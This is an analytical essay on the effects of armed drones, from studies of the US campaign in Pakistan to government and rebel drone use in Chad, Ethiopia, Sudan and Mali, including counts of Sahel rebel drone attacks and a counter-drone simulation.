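*Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* (Mir and Moore, 2019) compares violence over time in the parts of the region where American drones had permission to fly and the parts where they did not. In the year before the programme, the affected area had around 21 insurgent attacks and 100 casualties a month. Under the programme, attacks fell by about half (9 to 13 fewer a month) and casualties by at least half (51 to 86 fewer a month).

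The damage from the strikes was too small to explain such a fall. Mir and Moore attribute much of it to fear, because insurgents who expected a strike at any moment could no longer move around, communicate or trust one another. In *The U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited*, Mir draws on interviews with surviving mid-level members of al-Qaeda and the Pakistani Taliban, who described desertions and a shortage of men. Leaders and fighters suspected each other of spying for the drone programme, and this suspicion also made it hard for both organisations to absorb new recruits.

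Osama bin Laden's letters fit this account. *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (Johnston and Sarbahi, 2016) quotes documents in which he told his men not to leave their safe houses on clear days. He also advised them to move to Kunar, an Afghan province with enough mountains and trees to hide hundreds of fighters from aircraft.

In Kalyvas's account of territory, a government shut out of an area can hardly use selective violence there. Johnston and Sarbahi argue that drones change this, because a drone can collect information in such an area and threaten particular people from a distance. Rebels would then have to hide even where they are in control.

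Johnston and Sarbahi tested the effect of drone strikes by comparing the region's seven districts, called agencies, week by week from January 2007 to September 2011. They treated the exact week of a strike as close to random, because clouds, a shortage of aircraft or the working hours of the officials who approved strikes could delay one. An average agency suffered 0.88 militant attacks a week, compared with 0.68 in a week with a drone strike. The number of people killed or injured in attacks fell from 2.77 to 1.73 a week, although they think this probably overstates what drones could achieve. They found no sign that militants had moved their attacks to neighbouring areas.

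Johnston and Sarbahi could show the effect only for the week of the strike, and they counted attacks on civilians, not on soldiers. This may explain why their result differs from that of the political scientist Jason Lyall, who found that insurgents in Afghanistan attacked foreign troops more after air strikes, though the link was mostly not statistically significant for drone strikes alone. Johnston and Sarbahi suggest that Afghan insurgents could hit back at foreign troops nearby to protect their reputation, while militants in Pakistan's tribal areas had few such targets.

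### Evidence that strikes provoked attacks

Mahmood and Jetter reached the opposite conclusion by using wind as a natural experiment. Gusts make drones harder to fly, so the CIA carried out fewer strikes on windy days. Wind is unlikely to affect the number of terrorist attacks over the following week in any other way, so if fewer attacks followed windy days than calm ones, the likely reason would be the drop in strikes. They applied this test to 420 strikes between 2006 and 2016, allowing for earlier attacks, Pakistani military operations, the season and Ramadan.

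An ordinary statistical comparison showed no relationship between strikes and later attacks, but the comparison based on wind showed that strikes increased attacks. One strike led to more than four additional attacks a day in Pakistan over the following week. Mahmood and Jetter calculate that drone strikes caused 2,964 deaths and 16% of all terrorist attacks in the country during the period.

These two estimates are hard to reconcile. Four extra attacks a day for a week add up to 28 per strike, or nearly 12,000 for all 420 strikes. Those attacks would be 16% of the total only if Pakistan had suffered about 18 attacks every day for eleven years. The direction of the effect is therefore more credible than its estimated size.

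*The Wane of Command* (Rigterink 2020) compares armed groups whose leaders the CIA killed with groups whose leaders survived an attempt. The comparison is a good one because a miss often comes down to luck, for instance when the target has just left the building. The study covers 13 groups from 2004 to 2015. News-based records listed 137 strikes on supposed leaders, but an independent project at Stanford University recognised the target as a leader in only 45 of them. Of these, 15 killed the leader and 30 missed.

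Groups that lost a leader carried out more attacks than groups whose leader survived. The difference was statistically significant in three of the following six months, ranging from 48% to 70%. These estimates are based on only fifteen deaths. The CIA also got better at hitting its targets over the years, so successful and failed strikes came from somewhat different periods. Rigterink controlled for this by comparing groups within the same month, and found no other clear differences between the two sets of strikes.

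In her view, the best explanation is that leaders had been holding their fighters back. Experienced commanders know that killing civilians can lose a group its support, while the men below them often want more violence. After a leader's death, attacks on civilians, unclaimed attacks, infighting and splits all became more common. The effect was stronger in groups with tighter central control, because they had been more disciplined to begin with.

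### Why the Pakistan studies disagree

All four studies cover the same drone campaign, but they do not ask the same question.

| Study | What it compares | Where it counts attacks | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mir and Moore | Areas with and without drones overhead | Pakistan's tribal areas | Whole programme | Fewer attacks |
| Johnston and Sarbahi | Weeks with and without a strike | Tribal areas and their surroundings | Week of the strike | Fewer attacks |
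| Mahmood and Jetter | Windy days with fewer strikes and calm days with more | All of Pakistan | Following days and weeks | More attacks |
| Rigterink | Leaders killed and leaders missed | Worldwide, by the 13 groups | Six months | More attacks |

Mir and Moore measure the effect of drones arriving over an area and staying. The wind comparison measures what one more strike adds when militants already live under drones, so it leaves out most of the benefit of constant fear. Rigterink's comparison also leaves out most of this benefit, because a group whose leader narrowly escapes is frightened too. According to Political Science Now's *Drone Strikes Targeting Terrorist Leaders Could Increase Terrorism*, the effect of the overall threat of strikes still needs separate study.

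The results could fit together, as an invented example shows. Suppose the arrival of drones reduces attacks in the tribal areas from 21 to 10 a month, but each strike provokes one revenge bombing in a distant city. With three strikes a month, the tribal areas would have 11 fewer attacks and the rest of the country three more. Researchers who studied only the tribal areas would report that drones reduced attacks, while those who measured the response to each strike would report that drones caused terrorism.

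The disagreement over why strikes might provoke attacks is harder to resolve. Mahmood and Jetter think strikes radicalized ordinary Pakistanis. After strikes, articles about the United States in a leading English-language newspaper grew angrier, anti-American protests increased, and more people searched online for terms such as "jihad" and "Taliban video". But this is evidence of anger, mostly among people who were online or wrote for newspapers, and angry people do not necessarily join an armed group targeted by drones. Mir found no tangible increase in local recruitment, and Rigterink found no rise in attacks after strikes that killed civilians.

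Unclaimed attacks became more common in both studies. Mahmood and Jetter see them as a sign that people outside the established groups were taking up arms, while Rigterink attributes them to members whom leaders could no longer control and were embarrassed to acknowledge. Her account has more support because she also found splits and infighting, which public anger would not explain.

No one knows how many civilians died, either. Rigterink cites an estimate that civilians made up 32% of the dead between 2004 and 2010, but gives reasons to distrust all such figures. American officials tended to assume that any man of military age was a militant, armed groups often closed off the sites of strikes, and Pakistani newspapers printed high numbers without evidence.

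Mir and Moore's comparison is the most relevant to a government trying to regain territory, because it shows what drones can do to rebels in their own strongholds. But according to *Were Drone Strikes Effective* (2022), which uses captured al-Qaeda documents to assess the campaign, none of the scholars in this debate has claimed that strikes alone could defeat al-Qaeda.

### What the programme needed

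Mir attributes the effectiveness of the U.S. campaign in Pakistan to more than aircraft. The United States had detailed knowledge of the civilian population among whom the militants were hiding. It intercepted communications on a large scale, used drones to learn the daily routines of whole districts, and received population data and covert help from Pakistani intelligence. It could also act on information before it went out of date, because armed drones flew from nearby bases and the officers running the campaign had wide authority to strike.

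The United States also flew armed drones in Yemen, but it lacked these advantages there and struggled to find its targets. Until 2013, according to Mir's interviews with American officials and a leaked government document, it did not keep up aerial surveillance of the areas it was targeting. The Yemeni state could offer little help, and strict rules limited strikes.

Checks on drone strikes protect civilians, but they also use up some of the time in which a target can still be found. In 2011 an American drone fired two missiles at a peaceful tribal council in Datta Khel, in North Waziristan, and killed more than 40 local tribesmen and members of a tribal police force. According to War on the Rocks, the Obama administration then reviewed its procedures and gave the State Department more say in strikes and Pakistani leaders advance notice of some of them. A weak state faces the same tradeoff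 between speed and care with far less information.

Ground forces also had to hold territory after drone strikes. Pakistan's army followed the strikes with its own operations, which Mir thinks consolidated the gains. He warned that Afghanistan's government was too weak to do the same, even if strikes badly damaged its enemies. The Taliban overthrew that government in 2021. In Shapiro and Siegel's formula, drones greatly increased the information the United States could gather without informers (*e*), but the United States still needed a local army to turn that information into control (*γ*).

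### Affordable air power for weaker armies

Most African governments had little useful air power before 2019, when armed drones began to spread across the continent. The aircraft that changed this are large medium-altitude long-endurance (MALE) drones. The two best-known types are the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 and the Iranian Mohajer-6. According to *The Myth of the Gamechanger* (Kurtz, Lacher and Tull, 2025), the TB2 can stay in the air for more than 20 hours, fly up to 150 kilometres from its control station and carry four laser-guided missiles. The Mohajer-6 can fly for about 12 hours, has a range of up to 200 kilometres and carries two missiles.

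Medium-altitude long-endurance (MALE) drones usually fly too high for the shoulder-fired missiles that rebels sometimes own. They cost less than crewed warplanes and are easier to operate, but rebels can seldom afford them or train the crews. By early 2025, 48 countries had armed MALE drones, and 23 of them had bought their first from Turkey. Turkey had supplied at least ten African countries since the start of 2022.

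*Death on Delivery*, by the British campaign group Drone Wars UK, lists at least 943 civilians killed in at least 50 incidents in Ethiopia, Mali, Burkina Faso, Nigeria, Somalia and Sudan between November 2021 and November 2024. One strike killed more than 85 people in the Ethiopian village of Ch'obi in October 2022. In December 2023 the Nigerian military, relying on faulty intelligence, twice struck a crowd celebrating a Muslim festival and killed at least 85 people.

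The figure of 943 is a minimum, because investigators cannot reach many of the places where strikes happen. It does not show how often strikes go wrong, since nobody has a matching count of fighters killed. The average of about 19 dead per incident suggests that many of these mistakes involved gatherings rather than a single misidentified man.

### Three conditions for a decisive advantage

Kurtz, Lacher and Tull, whose brief comes from a research project on African politics based partly at the German institute SWP, doubt that MALE drones often decide wars. They expect a clear strategic advantage only when three conditions hold together:

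- One side alone has such drones, and the other side cannot shoot them down or jam them. Rebels usually need a foreign state's help to overcome this disadvantage.
- The enemy fights in the open, holding territory or moving in large formations, instead of hiding and raiding.
- The land is open, with few mountains, trees or settlements to hide in.

Pakistan seems to contradict Kurtz and colleagues. Only the United States had armed drones there, and violence fell even though its enemies were guerrillas in rugged mountains. The likely reason is that the United States had better intelligence. Kurtz and colleagues are writing about armies that usually have to find targets without special forces, intercepted communications or satellites. Such an army can hit only what its drone operators can see. When the enemy fights openly on open ground, they can see some of what the CIA learned from years of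 surveillance.

The conditions come from comparing a few wars, not from statistics, and the outcome of a war has many causes. Their predictions can still be tested against recent wars.

### Chad, Ethiopia and Sudan

Chad comes closest to meeting all three conditions. Its rebels have had no foothold inside the country for two decades. They gather in Libya or Sudan and race across the desert towards the capital, N'Djamena, hoping that the regime will collapse when they arrive. They reached the city in 2006 and 2008. French warplanes destroyed much of a rebel column in 2019. In 2021 another column got within 300 kilometres of the city before ground troops stopped it, in fighting that killed President Idriss Déby.

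Chad's government bought at least three large Turkish drones from mid-2023 and soon bombed rebel bases just across the border in Libya. The main rebel group there scattered shortly afterwards, although attacks and arrests by a Libyan faction also contributed. In late 2024 Chad decided to end the French military presence, which Kurtz and colleagues take as a sign that drones had changed the balance of power.

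By early 2025 no new rebel column had set out for N'Djamena, so Chad's drones had not been tested against the attack they were meant to stop. Some observers doubt that they can replace French jets, because each can fire only a few missiles before returning to base. Rebels may also change their route. One fighter said after the 2021 defeat that the Central African Republic would make a better base, since it is nearer the capital and has forests and mountains.

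In 2021 forces from Ethiopia's northern region of Tigray left their cover and advanced across fairly flat country with long supply lines, where government drones found them easily. The drones helped to save the government, and Kurtz and colleagues accept that they may have tipped the balance. But they did not give the government control of Tigray. In December it halted its counter-offensive at the region's border, knowing that the same methods would not work against guerrillas in the mountains.

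Sudan's army is fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force that once fought rebels on the army's behalf. Both sides hold cities and fight along fronts. By early 2025 the army had carried out 373 recorded drone strikes and the RSF 31, and Sudan accounted for almost half of all drone strikes recorded in Africa since 2019. The army used Iranian and Turkish drones to follow RSF units and strike them more precisely than its jets could. It retook much of Omdurman, across the Nile from Khartoum, in 2024 and the city of Wad Madani in January 2025.

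The RSF's leader, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, blamed Iranian drones for the defeat at Wad Madani, but predicted that his men "will also get used to the drones". The army's MALE drones mostly operated near Khartoum and could not reach the RSF's supply lines in the west, so the army attacked those with ordinary aircraft instead. Retaking a city still required a large ground offensive.

The army's advantage was also temporary, because both sides had foreign sponsors. The RSF received intelligence from drones that the United Arab Emirates flew from Chad, and by December 2024 it had at least three Chinese MALE drones of its own. One-sided access is the easiest condition for a government to meet at the start of a war, but it can disappear within a year or two if another state arms the rebels.

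### Mali before 2026

Mali met only one of the three conditions fully. Since 2012 the government has fought separatists in the north, now organised as the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), and jihadists, chiefly the al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM. The government received its first TB2s in late 2022, and by late 2024 it had at least eight, along with at least two larger Turkish Akinci drones. The rebels had only small commercial drones. But most of them fought as guerrillas, and while the north is largely desert, the centre has more people and vegetation.

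Drone strikes rose from 21 in the year to September 2023 to 48 in the following year. Casualties from the strikes nearly doubled to 318, of whom 60% were reportedly civilians, according to an unpublished study that Kurtz and colleagues cite. After two years of strikes, the government had announced the death of only one senior figure, the Tuareg leader Fahad Ag Almahmoud.

About three quarters of the strikes were in the north, where targets are easier to see. Kidal, the separatists' stronghold, had 32 strikes by the end of 2024, while Menaka, the stronghold of Islamic State's Sahel branch, had four. Kurtz and colleagues suspect the focus on Kidal was partly political, because Malian nationalists regard separatism as a threat to the country's existence and a victory over it would be popular.

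Drones helped the army retake the city of Kidal, where the separatists were defending a fixed position. But elsewhere a few aircraft had to cover an enormous area, and small groups moved on before the army could act on its intelligence. Mali therefore lacked both factors that Mir thinks mattered in Pakistan. France had far better intelligence during Operation Barkhane, its own campaign in the Sahel, and killed many top jihadist commanders. The jihadist groups kept growing, and French officers admitted that the groups easily replaced their losses.

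Poor information also affects the choice of targets. *A Recurring Pattern* (Vandermeersch, 2026) covers more than a dozen strikes that the investigative group Bellingcat located by matching drone footage with satellite images. In July 2025 state television presented a strike in the northern town of Zouera as a successful attack on a terrorist supply vehicle, but the aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières reported that the strike had hit a market and killed four people, three of them girls. In March 2024 the army struck a parked pick-up in the town of Amasrakad and then a compound nearby. Witnesses and Amnesty International said that civilians died there too.

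The researcher Yvan Guichaoua told Bellingcat that such strikes fit a pattern of "guilt by location", in which people become targets because of where they are. An army that can see a truck but does not know who owns it will tend to make this mistake. Since Bellingcat could study only strikes with usable footage or witnesses, its cases do not show how common the pattern is.

Drones may have done more for the government's standing at home. Television regularly shows footage of strikes with dramatic commentary, and Kurtz and colleagues think the drones make the military government look modern and competent. One Malian officer told the French newspaper Le Monde that "it's due to them that we are still holding on", which would mean that drones were keeping the army in the war without winning it.

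### Russian strikes after April 2026

In April 2026 the FLA and JNIM attacked together across Mali, seized several towns and killed the defence minister at his home. The FLA announced it had retaken Kidal. Africa Corps, the Russian defence ministry force of about 2,500 men that supports the government, evacuated several outposts around the city, according to Janes, a defence intelligence company. The government thus lost Kidal, the clearest gain its drones had helped it make.

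Africa Corps, which Mali pays an estimated $10 million a month, had already been relying on aircraft more than on its own infantry. Since replacing the Wagner mercenary group in 2025, it has preferred to operate drones while Malian troops do most of the fighting, according to *Africa Corps Adds Drones in Mali* (2026), an article in the US military magazine ADF. The analyst Hannah Rae Armstrong thinks this approach closely resembles the French strategy that Mali's military rulers had rejected.

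After April the Russians struck much more often. Lewis (2026), in *Russia's Africa Corps deploys new drone in Mali as strikes increase*, reports an analysis by the Conflict Insights Group, an American research organisation. Recorded air strikes in Mali rose from just under seven a week in the previous year to nearly 16, and deaths from just under 25 a week to more than 60. These figures cover every kind of air strike by Malian and Russian forces. Each strike still killed between three and four people on average, so the higher death toll came mainly from the number of strikes.

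Some of the weapons were new to Mali. Africa Corps flies the Lancet, a small Russian drone that destroys itself on impact, alongside a surveillance drone that finds the target. The Conflict Insights Group identified at least ten Lancet strikes after April, including one that almost certainly hit a vehicle carrying civilians. Military Africa's *Africa Corps runs Mali's long-range drone war with Russian systems* (2026) reports that longer-range Russian drones based on Iran's Shahed design hit two northern villages in July.

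Africa Corps operates the aircraft it supplies. According to Military Africa, the investigative organisation The Sentry concluded that Russian commanders approve targets. Mali's government therefore has access to many more strikes than its own drones could carry out, but it has given up some control over who is killed.

Russian and Malian forces have retaken some of the lost territory, but the rebels still hold large areas. Nobody has separated the effect of the strikes from that of ground operations, and an army usually recovers some ground after a surprise attack. The rebels were also easier to target than before because they had to defend the towns they had taken.

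The army's ground forces remained exposed. In July the FLA and JNIM ambushed a joint convoy near Tabrichat in the Gao region, and Africa Corps reportedly left behind dozens of Malian soldiers, many of whom the attackers captured and executed. On the same day JNIM overran an army camp at Kouakourou in central Mali, and the next day it shot down one of the three helicopters sent in response. ACLED, which records political violence worldwide, cites both attacks as evidence of how much the Malian army depends on Russian support. According to ACLED, the army and Africa Corps also lost a Su-24 jet and a helicopter in fighting around the northern town of Anefis. Drones are also vulnerable on the ground. Al Jazeera's *Are 'low-cost, high-impact' drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?* (2026) describes videos, released by Islamic State's Sahel branch in early 2026, of its fighters breaking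 into military drone hangars and damaging several aircraft.

Garofalo (2026), in *Mounting Insurgent Pressure Tests Russia's Africa Corps Strategy in Mali*, finds no evidence that Russia is losing its military position. He judges that Africa Corps still has considerable air power but struggles to turn it into lasting control of territory. The model of Berman and colleagues also predicts this, since strikes add little to *h(m)*, the ability to take and hold a place, if no soldiers follow them.

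Weak intelligence makes this worse. Small Wars Journal (2026) argued in early March, before the April offensive, that Africa Corps relied on drones and other technical means but lacked accurate human sources to explain what these recorded. Strikes and raids had increased, but insurgent attacks had not slowed. Northern civilians who might have been sources were fleeing the country and reporting torture, killings and burned villages. If Malians react to this harm the way Iraqis seem to have, Africa Corps will get fewer tips as it carries out more strikes.

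The Conflict Insights Group expects the civilian deaths to bring the insurgents recruits. The Pakistani evidence on recruitment is a reason for caution about this forecast, but militants in Pakistan also had trouble using new recruits because they feared spies and constant surveillance, and there is little sign that JNIM faces the same pressure. The journalist Wassim Nasr told ADF that Wagner's killings of Fulani people in central Mali had already brought the insurgents recruits.

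Mali's government also no longer fully meets the one condition it once met. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) describes videos from the April offensive in which rebel drones dive at a Russian military vehicle and attack an airfield.

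## Cheap drones in rebel hands in the Sahel

The drones in the April videos cost a few hundred dollars each. Rebels in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, first attacked with such drones in September 2023, and by November 2026 researchers had recorded about 250 of these attacks. Most hit army posts and other fixed positions that had little or no defence against drones. Governments in the region are no longer the only side attacking from the air, but they can still bomb. The rebels' greatest success of 2026, the capture of Kidal, owed at least as much to the rebels' numbers, their alliances and a shrinking Russian effort as to drones.

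### Three years of attacks

In the first attack, in September 2023, JNIM used a small four-rotor drone to drop two home-made bombs on a rival militia in central Mali, but neither exploded, according to Corey-Boulet and colleagues. JNIM then used drones to attack an army detachment in Burkina Faso in January 2024 and a military post in Togo in April 2025. By June 2025 it was using drones over a wider area than any other armed group in the region, according to *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026), written for the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank.

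Lyammouri and Milnes judged that JNIM had stopped advancing. In the year to July 2026 it showed no new capability and relied more and more on drones that drop a bomb and fly home. Since then JNIM has hit harder targets. In September 2026 one-way drones, which destroy themselves on impact, struck a government drone base at Sévaré in central Mali, according to allAfrica's *Les jihadistes remettent la pression aux Fama et leurs alliés* (2026). On 28 September JNIM opened an ambush on a Malian and Russian convoy near Niono with drone strikes, and at least four Russians died, according to Noude's *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (2026).

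The FLA has attacked less often but with more skill, and it has a dedicated drone team called Unit 6. Its predecessor coalition first used attack drones in July 2024, at the battle of Tinzaouaten on the Algerian border. In June 2025 the FLA hit an Africa Corps convoy. In September 2025 it struck a control centre for the government's Turkish TB2 drones, though pro-government sources disputed the damage. In March 2026 it sent about 25 drones against an army camp at Gao airport, the largest rebel drone attack so far in the region.

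Islamic State has two branches in the area. The one around Lake Chad, known as ISWAP, carried out its first armed drone attack in December 2024. The Sahel branch's use of drones is much less clear. Its fighters attacked the airport and air base in Niamey, Niger's capital, in late January 2026. Serwat (2026), in *Reported drone use in the Niamey airport attack is the first-ever*, noted that reports disagreed on whether the attackers used drones, and that if they did, it would be the branch's first use of an explosive drone in Niger. But Dass (2025), in *African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack*, had already credited the branch with using one-way drones in a May 2025 attack in Niger that killed 64 soldiers.

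### Counting the attacks

Published counts for JNIM alone range from 17 to 187, partly because they stop at different dates and partly because researchers count different things.

| Source | Period | Groups covered | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dass | September 2023 to October 2025 | JNIM | At least 17 armed attacks |
| ACLED, in Al Jazeera's *Are drones, AI making it harder to fight armed groups* | 2023 to 2025 | JNIM | 89 uses, 69 of them attacks |
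| ACLED, in Serwat | 2023 to early February 2026 | JNIM | Over 100 cases |
| ACLED, in Corey-Boulet and colleagues | 2023 to mid-November 2026 | JNIM | 187 attacks |
| ACLED, in Corey-Boulet and colleagues | 2023 to mid-November 2026 | JNIM, the FLA and its predecessors | 235 attacks |
| Lyammouri and Milnes | September 2023 to 3 July 2026 | JNIM, the FLA and both Islamic State branches | 245 incidents |

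Lyammouri and Milnes count 245 attacks and ACLED counts 235, even though Lyammouri and Milnes stopped counting four months earlier. Much of the gap comes from scope, since their total covers four groups in seven countries and ACLED's covers two groups in four. ACLED also recorded 15 attacks by ISWAP, and the BBC's *How off-the-shelf drones are changing jihadist warfare in West Africa* put the number by Islamic State's Sahel branch at around ten in early 2026. Adding both to ACLED's 235 gives roughly 260 attacks by all four groups.

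The rest of the difference probably comes from definitions. ACLED separates attacks from surveillance flights, which made up six of the 16 ISWAP incidents that Serwat reported. Lyammouri and Milnes call their cases both "incidents" and "strikes", and include Niamey, where drones, if there were any, may only have been scouting. Their 245 cases average about seven a month. At that pace, their total would have reached about 275 by mid-November, not far from ACLED's 260.

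The attacks in both counts are recent. ACLED's figures imply that JNIM carried out between two fifths and two thirds of its 187 attacks in 2026, depending on which of the two earlier ACLED figures is right. Both counts may miss attacks, because armed groups film their successes, armies seldom announce their losses, and an attack on a remote post that hurts nobody may leave no trace. Weidmann's work on phone coverage suggests that these gaps are largest where there is no signal.

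### What the drones hit and what stopped them

Lyammouri and Milnes found that in 69% of the incidents, about 170, drones struck fixed sites such as army bases, forward posts, militia camps and police barracks. Most attacks involved one to three drones. In 23 cases the drones accompanied a ground assault, usually by about 50 fighters.

Small drones carry small explosives, and Lyammouri told Al Jazeera that they often did little damage. He thought the information the drones collect mattered more. Analysts believe, for instance, that JNIM used drones to watch for fuel trucks trying to break its blockade of Bamako, Mali's capital. Drones can show rebels roads and bases that their informers cannot reach, which gives them some of the surveillance that only governments used to have.

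Lyammouri and Milnes report that counter-drone defences engaged the attackers in ten of the 245 cases, but they also call the March 2026 attack at Gao the only case in which an active counter-drone system did so. The two statements are consistent only if the second refers to purpose-built air defence. At Gao, a Russian short-range missile system belonging to Africa Corps fired at the drones. In another of the ten cases, defenders reportedly jammed the radio link between drone and pilot, but the drones got through. Lyammouri and Milnes do not describe the other eight. In a further 18 cases, defenders fired ordinary weapons or used aircraft, and they definitely brought down a drone in only five.

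The best-protected sites did no better. Drones reached their targets at an air base in Niger and twice at the former United Nations base in Kidal without any recorded counter-drone response, and Lyammouri and Milnes count Niamey as a fourth such failure. The true number of engagements is probably higher than ten, because news outlets do not report drones that soldiers jam or shoot down far from a base, and rebels do not publish videos of them. ACLED recorded at least five JNIM drones that crashed or were intercepted up to 2025. Even if the true number were three times higher, defenders would have responded in only about one attack in eight.

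### Short of drones or short of pilots

Lyammouri and Milnes think that a shortage of drones, more than a shortage of skill, keeps the rebels from doing greater damage. The pilots have improved quickly. Among attacks where Lyammouri and Milnes could judge the pilot's skill, the share flown by beginners fell from about 71% in 2024 to 43% in 2025, while the share flown by advanced pilots rose from 3% to 16%. The groups have now used every advanced tactic that the paper lists, but they seldom repeat them. Ukraine made an estimated 2.2 million drones in 2024. The rebels would need factories or a state sponsor to approach such numbers, and they have neither.

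The attack at Gao shows why the two shortages are hard to separate. According to the journalist Wassim Nasr, 18 pilots flew the 25 drones. Lyammouri and Milnes worked backwards from Ukrainian training records to estimate what such an attack would require:

- about 8,600 hours of training, or nearly 480 hours for each pilot
- about 180 drones for training
- a wider team of about 54 people to support the pilots
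- a start perhaps as early as July 2024, 20 months before the attack and in the same month as the group's first basic drone strikes

On these figures, the FLA needed seven practice drones for every one it flew at Gao, so a group that lacks drones will also struggle to train pilots. Lyammouri and Milnes attribute the FLA's sparing use of drones the following month to a lack of pilots and equipment and to unreliable aircraft.

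The estimate is uncertain because nobody has seen the FLA's training. Lyammouri and Milnes adjusted the Ukrainian figures for ten local differences, including heat, dust and recruits' experience of video games, and gave each a range. But Ukrainian pilots train for heavily defended airspace. If the FLA sent less experienced pilots and accepted more misses, it could have prepared much faster.

In the attack on Gao, the Russian system reportedly intercepted 12 drones, and satellite images taken the next day showed no major damage. But the attack proved that the rebels could threaten one of the army's main bases in the north.

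### A simulation of better defences

Hardly any of the sites had counter-drone defences, so the attack record cannot show how well such defences would work. Lyammouri and Milnes tried to estimate this with a five-step simulation. They call the method "purple teaming", after exercises in which a red team of attackers and a blue team of defenders share what they learn. They compared sites that had no dedicated counter-drone equipment with sites at three levels of it, from devices that soldiers carry to a full set of radar, interceptors, microwave weapons and lasers.

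1. It takes one site, such as a military base, and generates a year of attacks in the numbers and types that the 245 incidents suggest.
2. For each attack it decides by weighted chance whether the defenders notice the drone in time and whether they stop it.
3. If fighters are also attacking on the ground, it decides whether they succeed without the drone.
4. It adds up the year's deaths and other losses.
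5. It repeats the year 10,000 times, varying the inputs, and compares the average losses at each level of equipment.

Lyammouri and Milnes ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates an uncertain result by replaying events many times with random variations. They applied it to military bases, mines, pipelines and city sites, under the present threat and a worse one that they expect within a year. AI had a supporting role. A model extracted the details of each incident from news and other reports and flagged inconsistencies for analysts to check, and AI also helped write the simulation program.

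The second-best level of equipment, a linked system of radar, jamming and interceptors, gave the best value. It costs about $2 million per site and $400,000 a year to run, and it reduced expected losses by 48% to 89%. At a military base, average deaths fell from 21 a year to about three. Most of the remaining deaths came from combined drone-and-ground assaults, because counter-drone equipment does not stop fighters on the ground. These assaults made up 16% of attacks on undefended bases but caused 65% of the casualties. Giving soldiers cheap smoke grenades for cover cut casualties by 17% to 25% at every level of equipment.

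Simulating a year 10,000 times averages out luck but cannot correct a wrong assumption. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base faces ten attacks a year and that each successful one kills two people. The base should expect two deaths a year if its equipment stops 90% of the attacks, and ten if it stops 50%. The simulation produces a steady average in either case, but only real engagements can show which rate is right. The Sahel data include at most ten engagements, so the stopping rates rest largely on data from Ukraine and on engineering estimates.

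Other inputs are equally uncertain. The low end of the 48–89% range is for pipelines, where saboteurs have placed explosives by hand, and the high end is for mines. Rebels in this region have never hit either with drones. The chance that ground fighters finish an attack after losing their drone is an assumption, set at about 20% for small groups and 90% for the largest. The finding that fighter aircraft are the best answer to combined attacks rests on six cases, mostly from Nigeria. When Lyammouri and Milnes tested the uncertain inputs, the rate of attacks affected the results most. They add that most sites seem to estimate this rate poorly.

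They conclude that the simulation can reliably rank the levels of equipment and show roughly how much each one helps, but that no army or company should base a purchase directly on its regional figures. That limit is sensible, but it fits poorly with their advice to buy the linked system for every exposed base in four countries. The ranking may also depend on the buyer, because the costs assume trained maintenance staff, spare parts and steady electricity, which weak states often cannot provide at remote posts. Equipping 50 posts would cost about $200 million over five years, or roughly what Mali pays Africa Corps in 20 months.

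### How Kidal changed hands twice

On 25 April 2026, JNIM and the FLA simultaneously attacked Bamako, the neighbouring garrison town of Kati, and Mopti, Sévaré, Gao, Bourem and Kidal. ACLED analyst Héni Nsaibia called it the most coordinated offensive in Mali in recent years (*Héni Nsaibia on co-ordinated attacks by armed groups across Mali*, 2026). A suicide car bomb, not a drone, killed the defence minister (Nasr, *What Were the Reasons and the Consequences of the 25 April Attacks?*, 2026).

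In Kidal, Malian soldiers retreated to the former United Nations base, where the Russians tried to organise a defence. Both forces left the city the next day. The rebels said they had agreed to let them leave peacefully, according to the Associated Press's *Mali troops and Russian mercenaries withdraw from Kidal after coordinated rebel attacks* (2026). Janes reported that the departing troops abandoned control equipment for Turkish drones. The government also withdrew from other places, including Ber and Tessit, according to ACLED's *Héni Nsaibia on fall of Kidal as a turning point* (2026).

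Lyammouri and Milnes found confirmed drone use at Kidal and signs of it in four other cities. But the FLA's published footage from Kidal shows only four drone strikes. The rebels may have made others without filming or publishing them, though a group that advertises its drone unit had good reason to show them. Earlier attacks may also have helped the rebels. In October 2025 the FLA struck drone control equipment at the Kidal base that the Russians abandoned the following April.

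Several causes that have nothing to do with drones also help to explain the defeat:

- Numbers. Africa Corps said that 10,000 to 12,000 fighters took part across the country, while it had about 2,500 men in Mali. A force explaining a defeat has reason to exaggerate, but the rebels probably had the advantage wherever they chose to attack.
- The alliance. Chatham House's *Mali attacks show security cannot be delivered by military means alone* (2026) describes the pact between JNIM and the FLA as the return of a partnership from 2011–12. In 2012 the groups' predecessors overran northern Mali without any armed drones.
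- Weak intelligence. Chatham House also thinks the attacks exposed the frailty of the government's intelligence networks, which failed to prevent simultaneous attacks on seven places.
- A less active Russian force. Russian fighters took part in 402 battles in Mali in 2025, down from 537 the year before, and Just Security links the limits on Africa Corps partly to Russia's need for men in Ukraine.
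- Economic pressure. JNIM's blockade of fuel and transport had caused shortages and price rises across the country, according to ACLED.

Drones probably made the assault on Kidal easier, but the evidence does not show that the city would have held without them.

The government also retook Kidal with little fighting. On 6 October 2026, a column of about 120 vehicles carrying Malian and Russian troops entered the city unopposed after the FLA announced a tactical withdrawal, according to allAfrica's *Malian Army Retakes Strategic City of Kidal After Tuareg Separatists Withdraw* (2026). The Associated Press' *Mali says its forces have retaken the northern rebel stronghold of Kidal* (2026) reported that the FLA's spokesman, Mohamed Elmaouloud Ramadane, blamed the withdrawal in part on "the disproportionate use of aerial assets" by Africa Corps.

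The recent thaw between Mali and Algeria, which borders the region, may also have hastened the rebels' departure from Kidal. Guèye (2026) raises this possibility in *Kidal : comment l'armée malienne et Africa Corps ont repris la ville*, and allAfrica's *La reprise de Kidal «consolide» la Transition* (2026) also raises questions about Algeria's role, without settling them. A month after retaking Kidal, the army had advanced no further in the region, according to allAfrica's *Un mois après la reprise de Kidal, pourquoi l'armée n'a plus progressé* (2026).

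### Who controls the air

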